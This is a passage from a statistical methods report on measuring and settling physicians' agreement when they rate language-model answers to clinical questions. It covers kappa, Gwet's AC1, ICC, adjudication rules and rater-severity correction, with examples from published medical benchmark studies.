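| Cohen's kappa | (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) | One physician's share × the other's share, added up over the categories |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement | As for Cohen's kappa, with larger differences counting more |
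| Fleiss' kappa | (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) | Each category's share squared, added up |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement | Average disagreement between any two marks in the data, whichever answers they belong to |
| Gwet's AC1 | (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) | Share × (1 − share), added up over the categories and divided by Q − 1 |
| Gwet's AC2 | As AC1, with partial credit for near matches | The AC1 value × the sum of all credits in the Q × Q table / Q |
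| PABAK | (observed − 1/Q) / (1 − 1/Q) | 1/Q |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two physicians, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two by counting pairs of matching scores. If three physicians score an answer 3, 3 and 2, one of the three pairs matches, so the observed agreement on that answer is one-third.

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa count a disagreement between marks of 3 and 1 the same as one between 3 and 2. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily. With quadratic weights, the usual choice, each disagreement counts as the square of the difference between the marks, divided by the square of the largest possible difference. On the COPD study's scale of 1 to 3, a difference of one level counts 0.25 and two levels counts 1.

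Suppose two physicians each score the same 100 answers, giving a 3 to 60, a 2 to 33 and a 1 to 7, and their scores differ on 24 answers. If every difference is a single level, with a weight of 0.25, the observed weighted disagreement is 0.24 × 0.25, or 0.06. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 0.195, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.06 / 0.195, or 0.69. If one physician gives a 3 and the other a 1 on four of the 24 answers, weighted kappa drops to 0.54. Unweighted kappa is 0.54 in both cases because it counts every difference equally, however serious.

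Krippendorff's alpha also accounts for how far apart the scores are, and it can handle any number of raters and missing scores. AC2 similarly adds partial credit to AC1. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is the kappa the physicians would have had if they had agreed just as often but used every category equally. With two categories, it is twice the observed agreement, minus 1.

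### The prevalence problem

Kappa can be very low even when physicians rarely disagree. Suppose two physicians judge whether each of 100 answers is acceptable. Both accept 92, the first alone accepts 4, and the second alone accepts another 4. They agree on 92% of the answers, but kappa is about −0.04, because two physicians who each accept 96% of answers would agree on about 92.3% by chance.

Each physician accepted 96 of the 100 answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04, or 92.32%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about −0.04. AC1 is 0.91 and PABAK is 0.84 for the same marks. The table shows how the measures change when both physicians reject some of the same answers. In every row they agree on 92 answers, and each accepts four that the other rejects.

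| Accepted by both | Rejected by both | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 91 | 1 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 2 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 82 | 10 | 92% | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 46 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Kappa falls as one verdict becomes rarer, because the physicians would then agree more often by chance. It also becomes unstable, so a single answer that both physicians reject raises it from −0.04 to 0.16. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same weakness, and both are also about −0.04 in the first row.

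Kilem Gwet, the statistician who proposed AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that physicians are certain about most answers and accept or reject the rest at random. The share rated at random is estimated as 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers accepted. With p at 0.96, that is about 15%. Half of those ratings match by chance, so the expected agreement is 7.7%, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or 0.91. A handbook chapter from AgreeStat presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant" alternative to an unstable kappa.

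Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the agreement Gwet expects by chance is really the rate at which two physicians with the same acceptance rate would disagree if they judged independently. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the marks become more lopsided, although chance then accounts for more of the agreement. In their example, two raters each accept 90% of cases but reject entirely different ones, which is the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

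The same is true of the invented physicians, who each rejected four answers but never the same one. Their AC1 is 0.91 even though their agreement is the lowest possible at their acceptance rates. This is a serious weakness of AC1 in a study meant to find unsafe answers, and kappa is more useful as a warning. Gwet's assumption is still partly reasonable, because physicians do not guess about answers that are plainly fine.

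Percent agreement predicts how often the two physicians would give the same verdict on another answer of this kind. Kappa shows whether they can identify the same unacceptable answers, and there is no sign that this pair can. PABAK adds no information beyond the percent agreement and the number of categories. When AC1 is high and kappa is low, kappa is low because most answers received the same mark, not because the physicians often disagreed.

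Separate agreement figures for acceptances and rejections are easier to interpret than any of these. When one of the two physicians accepted an answer, the other also accepted it 96% of the time (184 of 192 acceptances), but when one rejected an answer, the other never rejected it too (0 of 8 rejections). A practice worried about dangerous advice needs the second figure, which can be calculated from the four counts.

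In the German benchmark, Philipp and colleagues found that physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Kappa, however, was lower for the small model (0.618) than for the larger one (0.656). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so when the physicians agreed, they were mostly rejecting an answer.

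Kappa cannot be calculated from the COPD study's 82.25% for absence of bias without the original marks. The physicians could have produced that percentage by marking independently or by always marking down the same answers. Kappa for whether an answer deserved a 3 would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

One remedy is to add weaker answers to the set physicians score, so that both verdicts are common. Philipp and colleagues did something similar by choosing 80% of their questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word. Kappa from such a set is more stable, but it no longer measures agreement on the mix of answers doctors would receive from a good model.

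### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits total scores, such as points out of 10 or 24. For one rater it is:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, by Koo and Li (2016), lists ten forms of the ICC and recommends using four questions to choose among them. Do the same raters score every answer? Are the raters a sample from a larger group of physicians, or the only ones of interest? Will the study use one rater's score or an average across raters? Does a constant difference in strictness between raters count as disagreement?

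The label ICC(2,1) means that the same raters score every answer, that they stand for a larger group, and that the figure describes a single rater. ICC(2,k) describes the average of k raters. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients, gives the working formulas:

ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSR − MSE) / n)

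ICC(2,k) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (MSR − MSE) / n)

Here n is the number of answers, and the three MS values are mean squares, which statistical software calculates when it splits the variation in the scores by source. MSB measures variation between answers, MSR measures variation between raters, and MSE measures the remaining variation.

Suppose one physician scores five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points and another scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. MSB is 5, MSR is 2.5 and MSE is 0. ICC(2,1) is 5 / (5 + 2 × 2.5 / 5), or 0.83, because the second physician is always one point stricter. The ICC for what Koo and Li call consistency, which ignores constant differences between physicians, is 1. Consistency is enough for ranking models that both physicians scored. If physicians divide the answers between them, or if a model must reach a pass mark, differences in strictness matter and the team needs the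 ICC for absolute agreement.

The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. If the variance between answers is 4 and all other variance adds up to 1, the ICC is 0.80. If the team drops the weakest models and the variance between answers falls to 1, the ICC falls to 0.50, even though the physicians score the same way. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can result from answers that are too alike, and suggest at least 30 varied cases and three raters.

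### One rater or the average of several

The Spearman–Brown formula also shows how much of a reported ICC comes from averaging. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, the ICC for one physician's total score was 0.972. For the mean of two physicians' scores, the formula gives 2 × 0.972 / (1 + 0.972), or 0.986, which matches the reported figure. Averaging adds little here because a single physician's score was already so reliable.

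The gap is much larger when raters are less reliable. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* tested chatbots on questions about the period after a back operation and reports both figures for its three raters.

| Domain | ICC for one rater | ICC for the mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.524 | 0.768 |
| Completeness | 0.324 | 0.590 |
| Accuracy | 0.250 | 0.500 |
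| Patient safety | 0.246 | 0.494 |
| Clarity | 0.211 | 0.445 |
| Relevance | 0.154 | 0.353 |

About three-quarters of the variation in a single physician's safety scores came from something other than differences between the answers. The 0.494 for patient safety, read alone, might therefore wrongly suggest that the physicians roughly agreed on what was safe.

Adding raters can make almost any scoring scheme look reliable. If one rater's scores have an ICC of 0.25, the mean of 12 raters' scores has an ICC of 0.80. The ICC for the mean belongs in the report if the results use mean scores, because it accurately describes their reliability. It does not show whether the scoring instructions are clear or how reliable a later study with only one physician would be. It also doesn't apply to results that depend on individual scores, such as the share of answers that at least one physician called harmful.

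A reader can recover the figure for one rater when a study gives only the average. If R is the ICC for the mean of k raters:

ICC for one rater = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

An average of 0.90 from five raters corresponds to about 0.64 for one. From two raters it would correspond to 0.82.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of agreement measure depends on the kind of score and on which physicians scored which answers. The table draws mainly on *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025).

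| Marks | Every physician scores every answer | Pairs rotate, or some marks are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Categories without an order, including yes or no | Cohen's kappa for two physicians, Fleiss' kappa or AC1 for more | Krippendorff's alpha or AC1 |
| Ordered levels, such as 1 to 3 | Weighted kappa for two physicians, Krippendorff's alpha or AC2 for more | Krippendorff's alpha or AC2 |
| Totals, such as points out of 24 | Two-way ICC | One-way ICC or Krippendorff's alpha |

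Fleiss' kappa works with rotating pairs of physicians as long as every answer has the same number of scores. The one-way ICC suits studies where different physicians score different answers, but it cannot separate a physician's strictness from random disagreement.

Some teams average Cohen's kappa over all pairs of physicians. Philipp and colleagues did this for the 45 pairs on their panel, using only the shared core of questions. Outside the core, the tenth physician rated only disputed sets of answers, and including those ratings would have made the panel look less consistent than it was.

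The COPD study could have reported percent agreement in each domain, Krippendorff's alpha for the individual marks and an ICC for the averages. The irrCAC package for the statistics program R, free on CRAN, calculates percent agreement, AC1, alpha and several versions of kappa from one table of marks.

### What the published figures depend on

Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, gave 30 written cases to three family doctors, three internists and two cardiologists. The eight clinicians rated each patient's risk of heart disease and stroke as low-to-moderate, high or very high under European guidelines. Three other cardiologists had set the reference answers.

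Weighted kappa between individual clinicians and the reference ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and was 0.52 across all 240 ratings (95% interval 0.28 to 0.67). Agreement among the eight clinicians (AC2) was 0.44 (0.27 to 0.55). The reference had 5, 13 and 12 patients in the three categories, so the low values are not due to most patients falling into one category. The lowest and highest kappas are imprecise because each is based on only 30 cases.

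The kappa of 0.52 and the AC2 of 0.44 measure different things, because eight clinicians who all made the same mistake would agree closely with each other and poorly with the reference. Both figures are modest, even though the guidelines assign most of these patients to a category by a published formula. No clinician was ever off by two categories, which matters to patients, but neither coefficient shows this.

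Broad quality scales produce even less agreement. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians scored 150 hospital discharge notes written by language models, rating nine qualities, such as thoroughness and succinctness, from 1 to 5 and adding up the ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.326 (0.247 to 0.392).

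The physicians agreed more about which notes they preferred. When Burn and colleagues compared the models two at a time, any two physicians favoured the same one in 62% to 74% of cases, where chance alone would give 50%. One possible reason is that some physicians score more strictly than others. This lowers alpha, as it did for Krichevsky's raters, but does not change which note a physician prefers.

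Burn and colleagues also report a Kendall's W of 0.009. This statistic measures how closely several raters' rankings match, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value is hard to reconcile with the other figures, and nine physicians ranking at random would produce a W of about 0.11 on average, so Burn and colleagues probably set up the calculation in an unusual way.

The range of quality among the answers matters most in Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*. Five senior specialists scored reports by 16 models and 60 doctors on 60 outpatient cases. The published ICCs are for the mean of the five specialists' scores, and the last two columns convert them to ICCs for a single rater.

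| Domain | Models' reports, mean of five | Doctors' reports, mean of five | Models' reports, one rater | Doctors' reports, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.957 | 0.824 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Treatment principle | 0.922 | 0.712 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Prescription | 0.903 | 0.668 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Dosage | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Instructions for use | 0.645 | 0.643 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

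Xie and colleagues conclude that the scoring was highly reliable. That is mostly fair for the averages, but one specialist's mark for a doctor's prescription only weakly predicts the mark another specialist would give.

The specialists agreed more about the models' reports than about the doctors', probably in part because the models' reports varied more in quality. The 16 models ranged from some of the best of 2025 to small specialised ones that failed badly. One of the models, BianCang, gave the same traditional diagnosis in 42 of its 60 reports. Any specialist would mark such reports down, and these obvious failures raise the ICC. The doctors' reports were probably more alike, so the specialists had to agree about finer differences. The higher agreement therefore does not mean that models' reports are easier to judge.

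Measured agreement also rises when a team pools groups with different averages. For instructions on how to take the medicine, the ICC was 0.645 for the models and 0.643 for the doctors, but 0.748 for all reports combined. Several models scored more than a point above the doctors in this domain, and that gap adds to the variance between answers.

To compare studies fairly, readers also need to know how many points typically separate two physicians' marks. An average gap of 0.4 points on a five-point scale means the same thing whether the answers vary a lot or a little.

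### Narrow keys

Agreement was far higher in the translation study than in any of these. The ICC was 0.972, weighted kappa was 0.931 for the final diagnosis, and kappa was 0.980 for whether the patient needed hospital care. The physicians had a key for each case that listed the acceptable diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the necessary tests and the right decision about hospital care, so they mostly had to check whether the text matched the key. The models' average totals also differed widely, from about 11 to 19 points out of 24, which raises the ICC.

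A narrow key removes differences of opinion between scorers, but the scores still depend on the opinion of whoever wrote the key. Suppose the key for the teacher with a two-week cough wrongly required an antibiotic. Two careful physicians would both deduct points from a model that rightly withheld it, and their kappa would be 1. Statisticians call this high reliability with low validity, and Geijer and colleagues point out that validity needs an outside criterion. Adding raters who use the same key does not provide one.

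On the vignettes that El-Osta and colleagues tested, independent GPs chose the same first diagnosis only a little over half the time, although two raters applying the Royal College group's answers could have agreed on nearly every mark.

The team can measure this separately by having two or three clinicians who did not write the cases answer them before the main scoring, then calculating how closely their answers match the key. In the cardiovascular study, three cardiologists who had not written the cases set the reference. They first judged the 30 cases independently and disagreed on the final category for three. A study should report this kind of agreement beside agreement on the marks, because a kappa of 0.95 for the marks means little if independent clinicians often reject the key.

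### Why labels mislead

Many papers translate their coefficients into words. The usual scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

The same ratings can receive different labels depending on the measure of agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same ratings. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the kappa scale to AC1, because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa. Ferreira Santos and colleagues nevertheless call their AC2 of 0.44 "moderate".

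The cutoffs for interpreting agreement also differ between authors. In the German benchmark, the mean kappa was 0.612, which is barely "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. The mean Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.598, but *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists, uses a scale on which any alpha below 0.67 is poor. Scales for the ICC differ too. A value of 0.76 is "good" on Koo and Li's scale and "excellent" on Cicchetti's, which the pharmacists' study used.

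A label also does not show how uncertain the figure is. Koo and Li advise judging by the whole confidence interval. For the mean safety score in the lumbar fusion study, the interval ran from 0.29 to 0.65, which includes values they class as "poor" and values they class as "moderate".

How much agreement is needed depends on the decision the scores will inform. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to show that one model is much better than another over 400 answers, but it would be far too low if a single physician's verdict decided whether an answer was safe to show to a doctor.

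### Reporting agreement by stage and domain

A single agreement coefficient for a whole study hides large differences between tasks. In the German benchmark, the physicians' ratings had an alpha of about 0.60 for whether an answer was correct but only 0.208 for how difficult the question was. In a care-pathway study, physicians will probably agree more on the grade of COPD than on the choice of drugs. Pooling the care stages can even produce a high coefficient when agreement within each stage is low. If diagnosis answers mostly score 3 and treatment answers mostly score 2, the difference between the stages counts as agreement, even if the physicians cannot tell a good treatment plan from a poor one.

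The COPD study would need 28 coefficients of each kind, one for every combination of its seven tested steps and four domains. Each would be based on about 57 answers, so few that confidence intervals are essential. The cardiovascular study's interval of 0.28 to 0.67, from 30 cases, suggests roughly how wide they would be. Where the intervals are too wide to be useful, the team can combine related steps, such as the three before the diagnosis, and report that it did so.

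The random redrawing that the Polish team used for its scores also gives intervals for agreement coefficients. The dental study redrew its 132 answers, keeping the three raters' marks for each answer together. But the answers came from four chatbots responding to the same 33 questions, so the study's intervals are probably too narrow. Philipp and colleagues redrew whole questions instead. A care-pathway study should redraw whole patients, with all their stages and the models' answers.

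The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of cases. Philipp and colleagues note that theirs applies only to the ten physicians who took part. With three physicians, replacing one could change the coefficient by more than the interval suggests. Recalculating the coefficient with each physician left out in turn shows whether one person causes most of the disagreement.

Koo and Li ask authors who report an ICC to state the software, the model, whether the figure is for one rater or an average, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement. Geijer and colleagues recommend using two or more measures, which should lead to the same conclusion. When they don't, a table of how often each pair of marks occurred usually shows why. A table for two physicians and three levels has only nine numbers, and readers can calculate percent agreement, kappa or AC1 from it.

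## Why physicians disagree and how to settle a score

An agreement coefficient measures how much physicians disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Statistics can correct for a strict rater, but not for a case that leaves out a fact the raters need.

### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. In each verdict, a physician judged whether one answer met one of 34 criteria. The verdicts covered 29,511 pairings of an answer with a criterion, called items below. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of items.

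The analysis divides the variation in the verdicts among three sources.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (some pass more answers than others) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are harder to meet) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Severity is therefore a minor source of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the share of split items changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Severity still matters in a small study. A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians mark a criterion as met, and a study with one rater is subject to all of that uncertainty.

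The criterion affected whether an answer passed much more than whether physicians agreed about it, explaining only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced more splits than factual ones, but the wording of criteria and the length of answers together explained about 1% of disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians split. Physicians didn't agree more within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the dataset doesn't list their specialties, which had to be guessed from the cases each physician had marked.

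### What the 81.8% contains

The 81.8% can include differences between the answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the item. Suppose ten physicians with identical judgement check one criterion on 100 answers, half of which meet it. They never disagree, but the model would put 100% of the variation in the remainder because neither the physician nor the criterion explains any of it.

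Borgohain and Mariathas do not correct for chance agreement, but the published totals allow a rough correction. With 77% of verdicts positive, two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on 35.4% of items (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The study's physicians disagreed on 22.5%, so kappa is about 0.36 (1 − 0.225 / 0.354). This assumes two physicians marked every item, which is true of 94.1% of items.

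The same totals also show how much of the remainder is disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within an item is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11, or 62% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for severity leaves about 60% for disagreement. The other 22 points of the 81.8% are real differences between answers, on which physicians agreed.

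Some of that 60% may come from physicians who would contradict themselves. No physician in HealthBench marked the same item twice, so we cannot tell lasting differences of opinion from passing lapses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with borderline changes repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A vignette study can measure how often physicians contradict themselves with little extra work, using the same hidden repeats that detect drift.

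### Missing facts and implicit advice

Most of the features Borgohain and Mariathas tested predicted disagreement poorly, but missing information was a better predictor. For part of the dataset, a separate group of physicians had labelled each conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained.

| Kind of uncertainty | Items | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
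| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of physicians disagreeing by 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). Physicians may find it easy to agree that an answer rightly admits that the evidence is unclear. They were judging whether answers met written criteria, whereas El-Osta's GPs often disagreed when they had to choose a treatment themselves.

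The comparison does not adjust for the criteria, which may have differed among the three groups. Of HealthBench's seven themes, the one about asking for more context had the highest share of splits (30.0%), so its criteria may simply be hard to judge. The kind of uncertainty also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Filling in missing facts will prevent some splits but not most of them.

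Supplying a missing fact is still the easiest remedy for a case writer to apply. The model's answer for the invented smoker included starting an inhaled steroid, and whether that was right depends partly on how many exacerbations he has had, which the case had not given by the diagnosis stage. One physician might assume none and mark the steroid as an error, while another assumes two and approves it. In the practice round, raters who disagree can write down which fact they assumed, and the writer can add it to the case or the answer key.

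Physicians can also disagree because an answer leaves too much unsaid. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians checked the same answers from 11 models against the same criteria, making 82,500 decisions in all. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly fully qualified specialists. The groups were similarly strict overall, marking 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, but agreement varied with the model that wrote the answer. The physicians agreed poorly on 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

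Zheng and colleagues found that many disputed answers were broadly plausible but left emergency thresholds, drug restrictions or follow-up plans implicit. One physician might accept "Keep an eye on it and come back if needed" as safety netting, while another might not. A criterion that requires the answer to name at least two warning symptoms leaves less room for disagreement.

Many disagreements are harmless. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of questions about the records of patients with a bone marrow cancer, experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 items. Among the disputes that went to adjudication, the two answers were interchangeable in 39.2%, and the difference was clinically insignificant in 36.4%. Only 8.4% involved a clinically significant disagreement, while ambiguous questions or evidence accounted for 7.0%. A study that records the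 reason for each disagreement can report this breakdown, which is more informative to a practice than a kappa.

### Rules for combining marks

The rule for combining physicians' marks can change a study's results as much as the choice of raters. The table applies four rules to marks on the COPD study's 1-to-3 scale.

| Marks from three physicians | Mean | Median | Majority | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
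| 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | None | 1 |

The mean uses every mark, so it suits totals such as points out of 24. The median and the majority exclude the mark of a single careless or eccentric rater, but they also exclude the mark of a single physician who has noticed a penicillin allergy. For safety criteria, it is better to send any mark of 1 to a further reader than to let two other physicians' marks override it.

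Three physicians giving yes-or-no verdicts always produce a majority, which can make them look more united than they are. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a study of questions about electronic health records, used the verdict of at least two of three physicians. This settled every item, but Fleiss' kappa among the three was 0.566, almost the same as the 0.572 between two earlier reviewers, one lenient and one strict.

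To reduce the number of readings, two physicians can read every answer and a third can read only those on which they disagree. Suppose each physician reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Out of 100 answers, the first two agree correctly on 64, agree wrongly on 4 and disagree on 32. The third settles about 26 of those 32 correctly, so about 90 verdicts are right. A majority vote of three physicians who read everything would be just as accurate, but would take 300 readings instead of 232.

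The third physician never sees the four answers on which the first two agreed but were wrong. To estimate how common such errors are, the third physician can also read a random sample of the agreed answers, without knowing which answers were agreed and which were disputed. Several physicians can take turns as the third, so that no one physician decides every dispute.

If physicians still disagree after a discussion, the team has to decide what to do with the item. In a second set of 100 items, the myeloma study included 22 after adjudication and excluded 11. Excluding disputed items is reasonable when a test needs one fixed answer per item, but the remaining items are probably easier than the original set, so a model's score on them may overstate its ability.

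A study can also report physicians' disagreement as a result. If exactly two physicians had judged each HealthBench item, both would have marked the criterion as met on about 66% of items and as not met on 12%, and they would have disagreed on 22%. The share of criteria met is then 66% if both physicians must agree, 77% if the study averages their verdicts and 88% if one is enough. When two models differ by five points, the study should check whether their order is the same under all three rules. The order could change because some models' answers cause many more disagreements than others, as ClinConsensus shows.

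A panel of three physicians gives only a rough measure of how divided physicians are. If 80% of all physicians would accept an answer, a panel of three will still be unanimous 52% of the time, so unanimity is weak evidence that physicians in general agree. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied how many opinions are needed, using 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. A model trained on ten people's judgements of each pair matched the proportions of opinion almost as well as one trained on all 100, but models needed judgements from 20 to 50 people to learn which pairs divided opinion. Medical answers may need different numbers.

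### Adjudicating only the largest gaps

Many teams adjudicate only the worst disagreements to save time. One example is *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which a Polish team tested whether models reason worse in Polish than in English. Three physicians chose 30 vignettes from 54 candidates, and professional translators prepared matching versions in both languages. Six models each answered every vignette once in each language, and two physicians scored all 360 responses out of 24.

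Four of the models scored clearly higher in English, by 6.73 points for Qwen2.5, 4.97 for Llama 3.3, 4.57 for Meditron3 and 2.78 for OpenBioLLM. GPT-5 and Bielik, a model built for Polish, scored almost the same in both languages. The 95% intervals extend about two points either side of each difference, so GPT-5 could still score modestly higher in one language.

The two physicians' totals differed on 125 of the 360 responses, usually by one or two points. The team sent the 18 responses with the largest differences (the top 5%, 3 to 8 points) to a third, more experienced physician, whose score replaced the average of the other two. For the other 107 disputed responses, the team kept the average. The team was right to calculate its intraclass correlation of 0.972 before this step, because adjudication removes the largest disagreements and would have inflated the figure.

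The adjudication could hardly have changed the study's conclusions. If the third physician's score fell between the other two, it differed from their average by at most half the gap, or 4 points. Eighteen such changes would move the average of all 360 responses by at most 0.2 points. Even if all 18 responses had come from one model in one language, the model's average in that language would have moved by at most 2.4 points, less than the smallest of the four language gaps.

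The rule for choosing which responses to review is harder to defend. It selects the 5% with the largest gaps between the two physicians' total scores, so a careless pair would also have had only its worst 5% reviewed. The gap in total score is also a poor guide to clinical importance. The decision on whether the patient needs hospital care is worth 1 point and the final diagnosis 2, so two physicians could disagree about sending a patient to hospital without triggering a review, while three trivial differences about supporting findings would trigger one. A better rule, fixed before scoring starts, would send a third physician every disagreement about urgency, safety or the final diagnosis, and every response whose totals differ by more than a set number of points.

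Totals can also match by accident. If one physician gives an extra point for a test and the other gives one for a diagnosis, their totals are equal even though they disagree. Comparing the marks for each part of the scheme reveals the disagreement.

Llama 3.3 gave the right final diagnosis in 70.4% of the Polish vignettes and 79.3% of the English ones. These percentages match 19 of 27 and 23 of 29, though there were 30 vignettes in each language. The team may have left out responses on which its physicians disagreed, but the paper does not explain the smaller numbers. The English advantage is 9 points in the published percentages, but it would be 13 if all the missing answers were wrong and 7 if all were right. A study should give the number of answers behind each percentage.

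Adjudication also becomes biased if it depends on the result. When a team rechecks only the answers marked wrong, the model's score can rise but never fall. The team has to use the same rule for every model when sending answers to a third physician, who should not know which model wrote them.

### Correcting for severity

When physicians score different answers, a mixed-effects model can correct for severity by treating each mark as a sum:

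Mark = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the case + effect of the physician + remainder

Suppose Dr A and Dr B score the same 60 answers, and A's average is 2.2 while B's is 2.6. If A then scores only the first language model's other answers and B only the second's, the first will appear 0.4 points worse even if the two are equally good. The mixed-effects model estimates the gap between the physicians from the shared answers and removes most of it. It removes less when there are few shared answers, since part of the gap could be chance. The Polish study used a mixed-effects model with a term for the vignette but none for the physician, which was reasonable because the same two physicians scored every response.

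A mixed-effects model of this kind treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. The many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing, does not. It predicts the odds that a physician gives a mark of k instead of the mark just below it:

log(probability of mark k / probability of mark k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Each answer has a quality, each domain has a difficulty and each physician has a severity. Each score level has a threshold, which measures how hard it is to reach. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the domain has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold for a 3 is 0. For a physician with a severity of 0, subtracting the difficulty, severity and threshold from the quality gives 1. The odds of a 3 over a 2 are then about 2.7 to 1, so the probability of a 3 rather than a 2 is 73%. For a physician with a severity of 1, the result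 is 0 and the probability is 50%.

The largest medical test of this approach in this report comes from examinations. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006) covers 10,145 candidates in the clinical examination for membership of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners watched each encounter and marked it independently. Differences among the 1,259 examiners accounted for 12% of the variance due to candidates, tasks and examiners, and more experienced examiners tended to be stricter. (HealthBench's 2.4% is a share of a total that also includes the remaining variation.) Correcting the marks would have left 95.9% of the results unchanged, changed 2.6% from fail to pass and changed 1.5% from pass to fail.

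The calculation worked only because enough examiners had marked alongside colleagues from other centres. This linked the groups, as rotating pairs do in a vignette study. The 2006 study suggests that pairing a strict examiner with a lenient one may be better than adjusting marks afterwards, because everyone can then understand the raw scores. A vignette study can pair physicians this way once the practice round has shown who is strict.

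Correction can have a larger effect when raters differ more. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed the marks that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. On raw averages, T5 scored highest among the models. After correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. Strict raters had marked one of those two. The analysis fitted a separate Rasch model for each source because a joint model would not work with the data. The corrected scores may therefore not share a common zero, so the new ranking needs confirmation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

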